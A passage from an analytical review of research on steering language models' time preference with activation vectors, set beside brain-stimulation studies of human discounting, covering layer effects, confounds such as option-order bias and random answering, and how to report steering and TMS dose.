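They did this with 71 pairs of prompts. The largest effect came from layer 24's attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Replacing its output gave a disruption score of about 0.56, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model behaves as it did on the other prompt. The next-largest effects came from attention at layer 21 and from the components that process each token separately at layers 31 and 35.

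Patching is slow when a model has many components, so the researchers also used attribution, which estimates the effect of every component from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Attribution is faster than patching, but it only estimates the result of an intervention. The researchers applied it to two kinds of prompt and also trained probes. All four analyses pointed to layers 17 to 35.

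That range includes 19 of the 36 layers, so it doesn't narrow the search much. Attention at layer 24 is a more specific finding, because it stood out in patching and in both attribution analyses. Attribution alone would not have been enough, since on the short two-option questions it spread the effect so widely that no component accounted for 1% of it. These layers also aren't specific to time preference, since a probe on layers 19 to 31 could predict with about 95% accuracy how many errors had accumulated in a chain of mathematical reasoning.

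For steering, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 pairs of answers that imply a short or long horizon without any time words, so that the steering vector wouldn't just encode the vocabulary of dates and deadlines. One pair contrasts firefighting and troubleshooting with building a culture and developing capabilities. According to the paper's main text, the vector is derived from the trained probe, but the formula in the steering appendix is an ordinary difference of means. In both descriptions, it comes from layer 26. The researchers rescaled it to length 1 and added that same vector at other layers, at every token.

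The researchers tested the steering on 20 new questions whose answers do mention time. Their score is the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, so it is positive when the model favours the long-term answer. The score was 0.17 without steering and 1.39 with steering at layer 22 and a strength of 50. They describe this rise of 1.22 as a 3.4-fold change in relative odds, because e^1.22 is about 3.4.

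The score is an average per token, so the odds of a whole answer change by a factor of more than 3.4. If both answers were four tokens long, the odds would change by a factor of 3.4⁴, or roughly 130. Even a large change in odds can leave the model's choice the same if it already strongly favoured one answer. The score doesn't measure how often the choice switched, but the percentages from Mráz and Shenk do.

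The sweep across layers and strengths tested only positive strengths, so the evidence that the vector works in both directions comes from 13 open-ended prompts, such as a request for advice to a team facing a major challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rated each response from −10 (short-term thinking) to +10 (long-term thinking). At layer 22 and a strength of 50, adding the vector raised the average rating by 2.2 points and subtracting it lowered the average by 4.0 points.

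The researchers didn't compare these ratings with human ones. They also instructed the rater to look for time-related words, so urgent language alone could lower a response's score. The steered model didn't have to weigh an amount of money against a delay in either test, so the researchers were right to call this evidence only suggestive.

### Reading a preference and changing it

Probes were most accurate at layer 26 of the smaller model, but steering there was relatively weak. Steering with a strength of 20 raised the score from 0.17 to 0.72 at layer 21, but only to 0.40 at layer 26. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model has largely finished computing its choice by layer 26. That would make the choice easy to read there but leave few later steps in which a change could take effect. Their patching results fit this account. In the worked example about the $20,000, restoring the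 residual stream at layer 18 had almost no effect on the choice, but restoring it at layer 19 recovered about half of the original preference.

Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar when they took vectors from layer 13 of a Llama 2 model and added them at other layers. The effect was even larger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, and it dropped steeply around layer 17.

Two features of the newer experiment make the gap harder to interpret. The researchers steered only at layers 19 to 27, and layer 19 did as well as any other at a strength of 20, so the best layer could be earlier than 19. They also used the same strengths at every layer, although residual stream vectors generally get longer at later layers. A steering vector of fixed length is then a smaller change relative to the activations at those layers, which would weaken its effect even if the preference were just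 as easy to alter there. Panickssery and colleagues warn that their own comparison of layers has this problem.

Mráz and Shenk found a different order. Their difference-of-means probe was most accurate at layer 24 on questions with time words and at layer 32 on those without, but steering changed choices between answers most at layer 44. The best layer also depended on the test, as the next table shows. Its second column gives the largest difference in long-term choices between positive and negative steering. The multipliers come from randomly drawn answers, for which the unsteered value was 3.22.

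| Layer | Largest gap in long-term choices | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | 8.48 | 1.63 |
| 28 | 25.3 points | 10.95 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 37.6 points | 15.20 | 1.10 |
| 36 | 37.5 points | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 28.0 points | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 44 | 59.4 points | 10.08 | 2.36 |
| 48 | 25.7 points | 15.11 | 2.09 |

Layer 44 had by far the largest effect on choices between answers but the smallest on the money questions, measured by dividing the multiplier at −128 by the one at +128. That ratio was about 4 at layer 44 and about 14 at layer 32. Picking the best layer on one test and reporting only that layer on the other would have badly underestimated the effect. Mráz and Shenk don't claim that any layer is uniquely best. The multiplier moved in the expected direction at all seven layers, which is better evidence than the result at any one of them.

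Work on risk preference has found the same dependence on the task. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, steered Google's Gemma-2-9B towards or away from gambles. Their main vector had its largest effect on choices between gambles at layer 39 and on the model's ratings of everyday risks at layer 8.

Probe accuracy can also mislead because a probe needs only a faint, consistent difference between two sets of activations to sort them well. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first recorded activations at a formatting token that was the same in every prompt. Their probe reached about 93% accuracy, but they describe the steering vector from those recordings as essentially noise. When they recorded at the last token of the answer instead, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the raw vector became more than ten times as long.

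### What else the vector may carry

In both papers, the long-term training answers differ from the short-term ones in more than time. Mráz and Shenk write that, besides abstraction and urgency, their vector may include strategic scope and the contrast between acting early and reacting. They add that if these dominate, steering changes a broad style of answering instead of time preference alone.

Removing the time words doesn't solve this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two language models check every pair of answers for differences in length, formality, specificity and tone, and revised or discarded the pairs that scored badly. But the pairs came from categories such as "fix versus build", "react versus anticipate" and "tactical versus strategic". Without dates, an answer seems short-term or long-term because of these other meanings, so better screening could not have removed them.

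The money questions are the best evidence that Mráz and Shenk's vector includes something about time preference. They involve only two sums and a delay, so a preference for abstract language would have little effect on the answers. Urgency is harder to rule out. The vector could lead the model to recommend taking the money now by making its advice more urgent, or waiting by making its advice more strategic, without changing how the model trades money against time. Researchers could help separate these explanations by writing some long-term training answers that are concrete and urgent, and some short-term ones that are abstract and calm.

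Zhu and colleagues show that a vector built from a contrast in meaning doesn't always change a model's choices. They built one vector from lists of words associated with risk and with safety, and it hardly affected which gambles Gemma chose. They built another from Gemma's own decisions. In each of 3,000 rounds, Gemma chose between two gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. Over many rounds, the gambles that remained showed which kinds Gemma favoured. The researchers used regression to find the direction in Gemma's activations that best predicted these preferences.

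Adding that direction made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. Zhu and colleagues measured this on only four gambles and used the same four to select the best layer, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would on new gambles. Single words are also a weaker starting point than the full answers that Mráz and Shenk used. Still, a vector built from the trade-offs a model actually makes is more clearly linked to preference than one built from answers that sound cautious or far-sighted. Neither time-preference paper built its vector from such trade-offs.

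### Comparing steering with a written instruction

Mráz and Shenk didn't test whether a prompt could have produced the same changes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their finding that the vector changes choices doesn't depend on this comparison, but a claim that steering controls time preference better than prompting would, because a written instruction is far easier to use.

In the "myopic reward" experiment, the instruction had a larger effect than the vector. When Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 13B Chat that it was myopic and cared only about immediate reward, the average probability of the short-sighted answer rose to 0.81, compared with 0.66 when they only added the vector. Using both raised it to 0.94. Subtracting the vector while keeping the instruction lowered it to 0.48, almost the same as with neither. A vector can therefore reinforce or cancel an instruction even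 when it has less effect on its own. Instructing the model to be far-sighted was about as effective as subtracting the vector, with probabilities of 0.43 and 0.44 respectively.

Instructions also have large effects on risk-taking. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), researchers gave language models a risk attitude by describing how they would value a coin toss, and then had them bid in auctions. Without these instructions, the models underbid by an average of 2.67. They underbid by 4.71 when told to be risk-averse, and Claude overbid by 8.40 when told to seek risk.

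The case for steering over prompting is more about precision than strength. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), a model chose between a stock-market fund and US government bonds. The researchers steered it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Steering and prompting both made the model more risk-averse, but steering did so more gradually as its strength increased. Prompts also activated unrelated concepts. It is unknown whether steering has the same advantage for time preference. To find out, researchers would need to give the same money questions to a steered model and a prompted one, and compare their indifference multipliers at each delay.

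## Checking that the preference itself has changed

A model can choose later rewards more often without becoming more patient. It may start answering at random, which pulls the share of later choices towards 50%. It may come to favour the option listed second, or the one labelled B. It may respond more strongly to the size of a sum, so the extra money for waiting counts for more. Or it may read the question differently. For example, when Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user in treatment, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take the same $54 that day, because waiting might help with impulse control.

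### Two ways to reach the same share

Suppose a model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum in 30 days. A researcher offers five later sums and asks about each 20 times. The table gives invented counts of how often the model chose the later sum before steering and after each of two interventions.

| Sum in 30 days | Before steering | After a fall in k | After half the answers become random |
|---|---|---|---|
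| $110 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $120 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $140 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| $160 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| $200 | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Total out of 100 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Both interventions raise the share of choices for the later sum from 30% to 40%. Lowering k from 0.020 to about 0.017 moves the sum at which the model is indifferent from $160 to about $150. Making half the answers random leaves both k and the $160 indifference point unchanged but flattens the choice curve. The model then accepts $110 a quarter of the time and turns down $200 three times as often as before.

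A reliability score from *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, distinguishes a fall in k from random answering. A perfectly consistent chooser waits when the later sum is above some threshold and takes the money now when it is below. The researchers find the threshold that best fits the model's choices, measure the average distance between the model's choice shares and this consistent pattern, and subtract it from 1. A model that chose entirely at random would score 0.5. For the five sums in the table, the score is 0.86 before steering, 0.86 after the fall in k and 0.68 when half the answers are random.

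A change in sensitivity to amounts is harder to detect, because the choices can stay perfectly consistent. Suppose that a sum's value grows with the amount raised to a power s, instead of in proportion to the amount. The indifference multiplier is then

L / S = (1 + kD)^(1/s)

With k at 0.02 and s at 1, the multiplier at 30 days is 1.6. Raising s to 1.25 lowers it to 1.46, which looks like greater patience although k hasn't changed. A fall in k that produced the same multiplier at 30 days would give 6.6 at one year, while the change in s gives 5.4, so testing a wide range of delays helps distinguish the two changes. Choices that involve amounts but no delays, such as between a certain sum and a gamble, would test for a change in s more directly.

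Random answers can also distort the area-equivalent multiplier that Mráz and Shenk use. Their ratios run from 1 to 100, so a model that answered every question at random would get a multiplier of √100, or 10. The unsteered model scored 2.67, so a vector that only made its answers more random would raise the multiplier and make the model look more impatient. Subtracting their vector did raise the multiplier to 8.34, but other results show that randomness wasn't the main cause. The share of later choices fell from 54.7% to 36.3%, whereas random answers would have brought it to about 50%, and at a delay of ten years the model always took the immediate money. Random answers also couldn't have lowered the multiplier to 1.12, as adding the vector did.

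Questions that offer the same sum now or later are a useful check on steering towards patience. If a model prefers $100 in a year to $100 today, it has misread the question or favours the later option regardless of the amounts. Mráz and Shenk included 96 such questions at every steering setting, but these make up only about 0.1% of the logarithmic scale behind the multiplier. A model could therefore fail all of them with almost no effect on the summary figure, so researchers should report the answers separately.

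### Testing for noise in a stimulation experiment

Researchers who stimulate the brain have to rule out the same alternatives, since magnetic pulses might make people careless. Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018) did so in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, while studying why people are more patient when the sums are larger. Their average volunteer was roughly indifferent between $20 now and $24 in two weeks, but strongly preferred $2,400 in two weeks to $2,000 now, even though the premium for waiting is 20% in both cases. The researchers suspected that large sums prompt people to use more self-control, and that this depends on the DLPFC.

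Thirty people took part, and 27 remained in the analysis after two withdrew and one moved too much during stimulation. Fifteen received TMS over the left DLPFC and 12 over the right, at one pulse per second for 15 minutes. Each person also had two baselines, one from a sham session on the same day, with the coil turned away from the head, and one from answering the same kind of questions online two days earlier. Each time, the volunteers made 20 hypothetical choices about sums of around $20 and 20 about sums of around $2,000, with delays of two or four weeks. The premiums were ten times smaller for the large sums, so that both sets were about equally difficult.

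TMS greatly reduced the difference in k between small and large sums, compared with either baseline, and it did so in 26 of the 27 people. For small sums alone, k did not change reliably, although a supplementary analysis closer to Figner's methods showed a small effect. It made no difference which side the researchers stimulated, whereas Figner and colleagues had found an effect only when they stimulated the left.

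Ballard and colleagues then tested in three ways whether the volunteers had simply become erratic:

- They fitted a noise parameter along with k, and it did not change. They put little weight on this, because 20 choices per condition pin the parameter down poorly.
- They counted how many choices agreed with each person's own fitted k. Random responding should have lowered the number, but TMS raised it. The degrees of freedom suggest that this test covered only about 15 people.
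- They worked out the k at which each pair of options would be equally attractive, and divided the questions into two halves by that value. Someone who ignored the amounts and delays would choose the sooner reward equally often in both halves. TMS changed how often people chose it overall but did not detectably change the difference between the halves.

The third result would be weak evidence by itself, because it is only the lack of a detected difference in a small sample. Together with the rise in consistent choices, it makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

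One sentence in the results almost certainly reverses the direction of the effect by mistake. It states that people were less likely to choose the smaller, sooner reward under stimulation. For large sums, where the effect was strongest, that would mean greater patience and so a bigger gap between k for small sums and k for large sums. But the gap shrank, according to the main analysis and the caption of the first figure. Since k for small sums stayed about the same, k for large sums must have risen, which means people became more impatient about large sums. Ballard and colleagues have published their data, so anyone who needs to be sure can check.

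The experiment has two other problems. The researchers did not record who had real stimulation first, so they couldn't check whether its effects carried over into the sham session. They also asked questions that spelled out the zeros, such as "$20 now and $0 in two weeks", which usually makes people more patient. TMS weakened this effect compared with the online baseline but not compared with sham. Neither problem weakens the main result much, since it held against both sham and the online baseline.

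If Ballard and colleagues had tested only small sums, they would probably have concluded that stimulation had no effect. A steering vector could also work for some sums and not for others. Mráz and Shenk varied the immediate sum from $30 to $800, but their published multipliers combine all the sizes, so it is unclear whether the vector had the same effect on small and large payments.

### When the model has no stable preference to begin with

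It is hard to say how patient these models are even before steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare discount rates below 0.005 for models with 0.013 for people, but the model rates came mostly from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answering in character. For the ordinary condition, they told the model it was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. They then steered a different version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so the questionnaire doesn't provide a baseline for the steered model.

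The rates also vary widely between questions. When the researchers searched for the sums at which Qwen3-4B switches to waiting, the median k was 0.018 but the mean was 0.076, because a few rates were extremely high. They found a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions for Qwen3-4B, but on only eight for Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, because the $31 was available immediately.

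The model used in the steering experiments did badly on a simpler test. It had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and some prompts gave a deadline by which the money had to be useful. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model still chose the ten-year payment in 47% to 53% of cases.

The model produced these figures by almost always choosing whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it kept the same choice in only 6% of pairs at one year, none at two years and 6% at five. Averaging over both orders, as careful experimenters do, turns this into a share of about 50%, which can be mistaken for indecision. With no deadline, by contrast, the model chose the ten-year payment 96% of the time and kept its choice in 92% of pairs.

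Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the same 960 prompts on 30 models. At deadlines of one to five years, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always made the workable choice. The original Qwen3-4B did so 24% of the time, and most open-weight models of that size or smaller scored below 50%. The researchers argue that the Claude models followed a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", instead of reasoning about the deadline. Their evidence is that the smaller Claude models' choices began to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But correct reasoning would also produce a switch at exactly ten years, and at longer deadlines both options pay out in time, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

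In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a different kind of incoherence. They had Qwen3-4B reason before choosing between sums at various delays, and fitted this formula to its answers:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

Here d is the extra delay, r is the premium for waiting, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient b₁ is the weight on delay, b₂ is the weight on the premium, and b₀ is a general leaning towards the later option. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at r = −(b₀ + b₁d) / b₂. For a chooser who dislikes waiting, this premium rises with the delay. It rose for the larger Qwen3-8B but fell for Qwen3-4B, which means that Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for a longer wait.

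Qwen3-4B's choices on this test don't follow a discount curve, so if a vector made it choose later rewards more often, it would make little sense to say that its discount rate had fallen. The vector might only have raised b₀. The same applies to the steered Qwen3 model at deadlines of one to five years, where its answers depended on the order of the options. In such cases a researcher can report that steering changed the answers, but the model had no stable preference to change. Researchers should limit claims about preference to the delays and amounts at which the unsteered model's choices pass these checks.

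Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat the instability as a reason to control time preference explicitly. This is reasonable if steering also makes the choices more stable, but they don't report testing whether the steered model's choices are coherent. Tak and colleagues tested this when they steered a model towards emotions such as fear, measuring how often its decisions satisfied basic rules of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Compliance fell modestly as steering grew stronger, whether they used prompts or vectors. An intervention can therefore shift a preference and also make it less coherent.

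*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) corrected for option order statistically. It estimated the preferences of 20 models with a formula that includes a constant for position, and removed that constant from their scores. A researcher could add a similar term to the formula above. The correction helps only if the answers still depend on the options themselves, because little is left to estimate when the order decides nearly every answer.

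Mráz and Shenk's money questions always mentioned the immediate sum first, so a vector that made their model favour the first option would have raised the model's multiplier. A general bias towards the first option would not obviously explain why the effect grew with the length of the delay. Asking every question in both orders would show whether the order of the options caused the effect.

### Own choice, advice and imitation

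Researchers can give a model different tasks when they pose a choice between money now and money later. Mráz and Shenk asked for advice. In *EconEvals*, the model makes the decision on a user's behalf. In their questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the model to imitate a particular kind of person.

A model may treat even a plain question as a request to imitate people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange with a model that had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. When asked how it knew what to choose, the model answered that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. But if this account is right, a steering vector could change the answers by changing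 what the model assumes about a typical person.

If a vector makes a model recommend waiting, people who ask it about savings may get different advice, but the same model won't necessarily pass up a quick result for a better one later when it works as an agent. To find out how far the effect extends, researchers could use the same sums and delays to ask the model what it would choose for itself, what it would advise, and what it thinks most people would choose. If steering changed the prediction about other people as much as the advice, that would suggest a change in how the model represents such choices in general.

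*EconEvals* includes another useful version, in which the user states an annual interest rate for the model to apply. At 5%, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year, so the model should take $100 now over $104 in a year, but wait for $106. The researchers call its accuracy on such questions a competency score. Steering that changes only the model's default preference should not change this score. If a vector makes the model wait for $104, it has either damaged the model's arithmetic or overridden the user's instruction.

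### How far different measures agree

Researchers can measure the effect of steering by the option a model picks, the probabilities it assigns to each answer, the text it writes or what it does in a task. These measures sometimes disagree, even within one experiment. Mráz and Shenk recorded both choices and average log-probabilities when they steered Qwen3-32B at seven layers. The difference in log-probability between positive and negative steering was nearly the same at layers 44 and 48 (0.81 and 0.82), but the difference in choices was 59.4 percentage points at layer 44 and only 25.7 at layer 48. Log-probabilities can reveal small effects, but they predict poorly how many decisions will change.

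In the smaller Qwen3 model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found broadly similar results with free text and log-probabilities. Both measures showed stronger effects at layers 19 to 22 than at layer 26, but the exact ranking of layers differed. At a strength of 50, the effect on log-probabilities was largest at layers 21 and 22, whereas the largest shift towards short-term writing, 5.7 points on the 20-point scale, came from layer 19.

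Written reasoning can also contradict the choice it accompanies. In the heroin-user role, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days and gave reasons for taking the money now. When the later sum rose to $925, it gave almost the same reasons but then chose to wait. Scoring only the reasoning would have produced two impatient answers, while scoring only the final word would have shown a switch.

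*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with how they acted in 3,000 described dilemmas. The agreement between the two depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between the rankings from the two tests was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the ranking test, because the researchers then left out comparisons on which it showed no clear preference. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and for many the correlation fell to around zero or below.

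A forced choice can produce an apparent preference when a model would otherwise decline to state one. This seems a minor problem for Mráz and Shenk's money questions. Their model could answer that it depends, and did so in only 0.15% of cases, although the instruction to use just a few words may have discouraged that answer.

Mahajan and colleagues still only described dilemmas to the models, whereas Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the task it had chosen. Preferences about which kinds of questions to answer typically correlated at 0.79 between models, but preferences about occupational tasks correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6. This difference suggests that preferences found with short questions may not carry over to longer work. However, the correlations compare different models, so they don't measure whether one model's stated choices predict its actions.

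Neither time-preference paper gave the steered model a task in which it had to wait for a benefit. Such a task would need careful design, because longer tasks usually involve more work as well as more waiting. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks such as alphabetical sorting, and that more capable models showed this tendency more strongly. An agent that takes a quick, small reward might therefore be avoiding tedium rather than delay. A better test would keep the amount of work the same and vary only when the result arrives.

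### A minimum set of measurements

A change in time preference should move the indifference multiplier, and move it most at long delays. The consistency of the model's choices and its ability to follow a stated interest rate should stay about where they were. To show this, a researcher needs at least the following measurements, each taken with and without steering:

- Choices across a grid of amounts and delays, with the multiplier reported at each delay. The grid should include equal sums and pairs with no delay between them, where the right answer doesn't depend on patience.
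- Several sampled answers to each question, with a reliability score or the slope of the choice curve, to detect random responding.
- Every question in both orders and with at least two sets of labels, with the share of pairs in which the choice stays the same.
- At least two sizes of payment, reported separately, and some choices between amounts without delays.
- Accuracy when the user states an interest rate or a deadline.
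- The same grid as the model's own choice and as advice to a user.
- One measure besides the forced choice, preferably a task in which the model has to act on what it chose.
- The share of answers that were neutral or that the scoring program could not classify.

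## Setting and reporting the dose

All of these measurements depend on the dose, which is the effective size of an intervention where it acts. The number on a stimulator's dial or the coefficient in code is only a setting, and the same setting can be a weak dose in one brain or layer and a strong one in another.

### What a stimulator setting leaves out

A magnetic pulse over the prefrontal cortex produces no visible response, so researchers usually calibrate on the motor cortex, where a strong enough pulse makes a finger twitch. The weakest setting that does this reliably is the motor threshold, and most papers give their intensity as a percentage of it. In *Disruption of Right Prefrontal Cortex by Low-Frequency Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Knoch, Gianotti and colleagues (2006) stimulated men at 100% of threshold before a gambling task. The men's thresholds ranged from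 35% to 52% of the machine's maximum output, so some needed a setting about one and a half times as high as others.

Scaling to the motor threshold corrects for some differences between people, such as skull thickness. A thicker skull keeps the coil further from the brain, which weakens the field there. But the threshold is measured at the motor cortex, and the DLPFC can lie at a different depth and fold differently, which changes the induced field. Its neurons may also respond differently to that field. The same percentage of motor threshold can therefore give two people different prefrontal doses.

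Some volunteers get less than the stated percentage of their threshold. Ballard and colleagues aimed for 120%, but anyone whose threshold was above 83% of the machine's maximum output got the maximum instead. A volunteer with a threshold of 90% would have received 111% of it. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, researchers aimed for 80% of a threshold measured with the hand muscle slightly tensed, and capped the output at 45%. The average threshold was 58%, so a volunteer with that threshold needed 46.4%, slightly more than the cap. One with a threshold of 70% would have received only 64% of threshold.

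Moro and colleagues list the intensities used in studies of discounting. Besides the experiments already described, the list includes work by Cho, Essex, Sheffer and Teti Mayer and their colleagues. The table gives a selection from the list.

| Experiment | Target and protocol | Listed % of motor threshold | People | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figner, 2010 | Left DLPFC, 1 pulse per second | 54 | 18 | Steeper |
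| Essex, 2012 | Left DLPFC and parietal cortex, 1 pulse per second | 54 | 16 | Steeper |
| Cho, 2010 and 2012 | Right DLPFC, continuous theta burst | 80 | 7 and 8 | Shallower |
| Soutschek, 2016 | Right TPJ, continuous theta burst | 80 | 22 and 20 | Steeper |
| Sheffer, 2013 | Left DLPFC, high frequency | 110 | 47 smokers | Shallower |
| Teti Mayer, 2019 | Left DLPFC, 10 pulses per second | 110 | 20 people with depression | No change |
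| Ballard, 2018 | Left or right DLPFC, 1 pulse per second | 120 | 15 and 12 | Steeper |

The 54% looks wrong as a percentage of motor threshold, because Figner and colleagues would then have used about half the intensity that Knoch, one of their co-authors, had used four years earlier. It may instead be a percentage of the stimulator's maximum output. For men with the thresholds in Knoch's earlier experiment, 54% of maximum output would be between 104% and 154% of threshold. This reading seems more likely because it would put the experiment in the same range as most of the others. It would also mean that, relative to threshold, the strongest dose was about one and a half times the weakest. Anyone copying the setting should take it from the original paper's methods section, not the review.

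Figner and colleagues found an effect only on the left, while Ballard and colleagues found one on both sides. If the first reading is right, Ballard's dose was more than twice as large, which might explain the difference. If the second is right, intensity is a poor explanation.

### Why the name of a protocol doesn't fix its effect

Theta-burst stimulation delivers three pulses at a rate of 50 per second and repeats the triplet five times a second. *Facilitation of Motor Evoked Potentials* gives the usual rule that 600 pulses without a break, which take 40 seconds, tend to suppress the motor cortex, while the intermittent version, with two seconds of stimulation followed by eight seconds of rest, tends to excite it. Researchers check this by measuring how strongly a hand muscle responds to single test pulses before and after the stimulation.

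Moro and colleagues, however, class both versions as excitatory, which changes how to interpret the experiments in the table. In Cho's experiments, continuous theta burst over the right DLPFC made people more patient. This implies that the right DLPFC normally makes people less patient if the protocol suppresses tissue, but more patient if it excites tissue. Soutschek and colleagues followed the usual rule and treated continuous theta burst as disruptive in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*.

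The usual rule, that intermittent theta burst stimulation raises cortical excitability and continuous stimulation lowers it, is the better default, but it holds only for particular pulse numbers. In *Determining the optimal pulse number for theta burst induced change*, McCalley, Lench and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people for two experiments on the left motor cortex. In one, each person received 600, 1,200 and 1,800 intermittent pulses and a sham on separate visits. In the other, each person received the same numbers of continuous pulses, plus 3,600, and a sham. According to *Use of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) for studying cognitive control*, a systematic review, 1,200 intermittent pulses lowered excitability and 3,600 continuous pulses raised it, the reverse of the usual rule. A person's response to one number of pulses also didn't match their response to another. *Prolonged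 Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation of the Motor Cortex Modulates Cortical Excitability* (Klírová, Hejzlar and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes earlier evidence that doubling the number of pulses reverses the effect.

The gap between blocks of stimulation also matters. In *The effect of stimulation interval on plasticity following repeated blocks*, 15 people received one block of intermittent theta burst stimulation, or two blocks five or 15 minutes apart. On average, one block had no effect, two blocks 15 minutes apart raised excitability, and two blocks five minutes apart lowered it. But only eight of the 15 people showed the increase, and only six showed the decrease. A group average can therefore have a clear direction even when about half the group or more does not follow it.

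What volunteers do after stimulation can also change its effect. In *High visual demand following theta burst stimulation modulates the effect* (2015), Brückner and Kammer stimulated the visual cortex and then had people either do a demanding visual task or look at a wall. Continuous theta burst made the visual cortex less excitable only in people who did the task. An intertemporal choice task might likewise alter the state of the DLPFC, but researchers can't check this by measuring a finger twitch. *Beyond the Motor Cortex* (2020) describes the action of theta burst on the prefrontal cortex as unclear.

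Only a few researchers have compared how different doses affect discounting. In *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Long-Term Smoking Cessation*, smokers received 900 or 1,800 pulses a day for 8, 12 or 16 days. Discounting fell more with more days of treatment (p = 0.035 for choices about $100 and 0.019 for $1,000). Doubling the daily pulses made no significant difference, but the reported statistics imply fewer than 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, adding pulses per day and adding days of treatment are different ways to increase the dose, and they need not have the same effect.

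Experimenters can report that stimulation changed choices without knowing whether it excited or suppressed the tissue. To draw conclusions about what the region normally does, they need to know which effect the stimulation had, and the protocol's name is weak evidence of that.

### When the effect depends on the starting point

The same dose may also affect people differently depending on how impulsive they were beforehand. Shen and colleagues reported this in 2016 for the effect of a more focused form of tDCS on impulsivity.

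When an effect depends on baseline, the group average can hide it completely. In *Linking Impulsivity to Activity Levels in Pre-Supplementary Motor Area during Sequential Gambling*, 23 volunteers decided when to stop gambling and bank their winnings. The average amount at which they stopped was almost the same after sham TMS (160.4) and real TMS (159.8). But the higher people scored on an impulsivity questionnaire, the more real TMS lowered that amount (r = −0.49).

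Using a questionnaire to define impulsivity was important. If the researchers had instead used each person's stopping amount after sham, some people would have scored high in that session by chance and lower in the next. Stimulation would then have appeared to calm the most impulsive people even if it did nothing. A researcher testing baseline dependence should measure the baseline separately from the session used to calculate the change.

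The dopamine drug studies show the risk of using baseline dependence to explain away every inconsistent result. In a small experiment published in 2010, Pine and colleagues found that levodopa made people choose sooner rewards more often. In 2019, Petzold and colleagues proposed that the drug's effect may depend on a person's baseline impulsivity. This would fit the idea that dopamine works best at an intermediate level, so a drug could help people who have too little and impair people who have enough. But when Smith and colleagues later gave levodopa to 76 people, it slightly lowered the average discount rate, the opposite of Pine's result. Several indirect measures of dopamine levels didn't predict who would respond. Pine's result may have been a chance finding in a small sample. Baseline dependence is a convincing explanation only if the researchers predicted both the dependence and its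 direction before the experiment.

A language model has a starting point too, and it can differ from question to question. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds of the later option raises the model's chance of choosing it from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. The push is the same in both cases, but the effect looks much smaller in the second. Researchers who compare models, prompts or directions of steering should therefore report changes in log-odds or in the logarithm of the indifference multiplier alongside the percentages, and say where the unsteered model started.

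### Three measures of steering dose

The coefficient α is the easiest measure of dose to report, but it is the hardest to compare across papers because they scale their steering vectors differently. Mráz and Shenk use vectors of length 1, whereas Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length at each layer. Raj's strongest setting is a coefficient of 2, which is the weakest nonzero setting in Mráz and Shenk's experiments.

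A better measure compares the added vector with the residual stream it is added to:

η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. Raj calls η the relative perturbation strength. Mráz and Shenk measured average lengths of 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48 in their test with two written answers. Dividing α by these lengths gives η.

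| Strength α | η at layer 24 | η at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| 64 | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| 128 | 63.4% | 36.1% |

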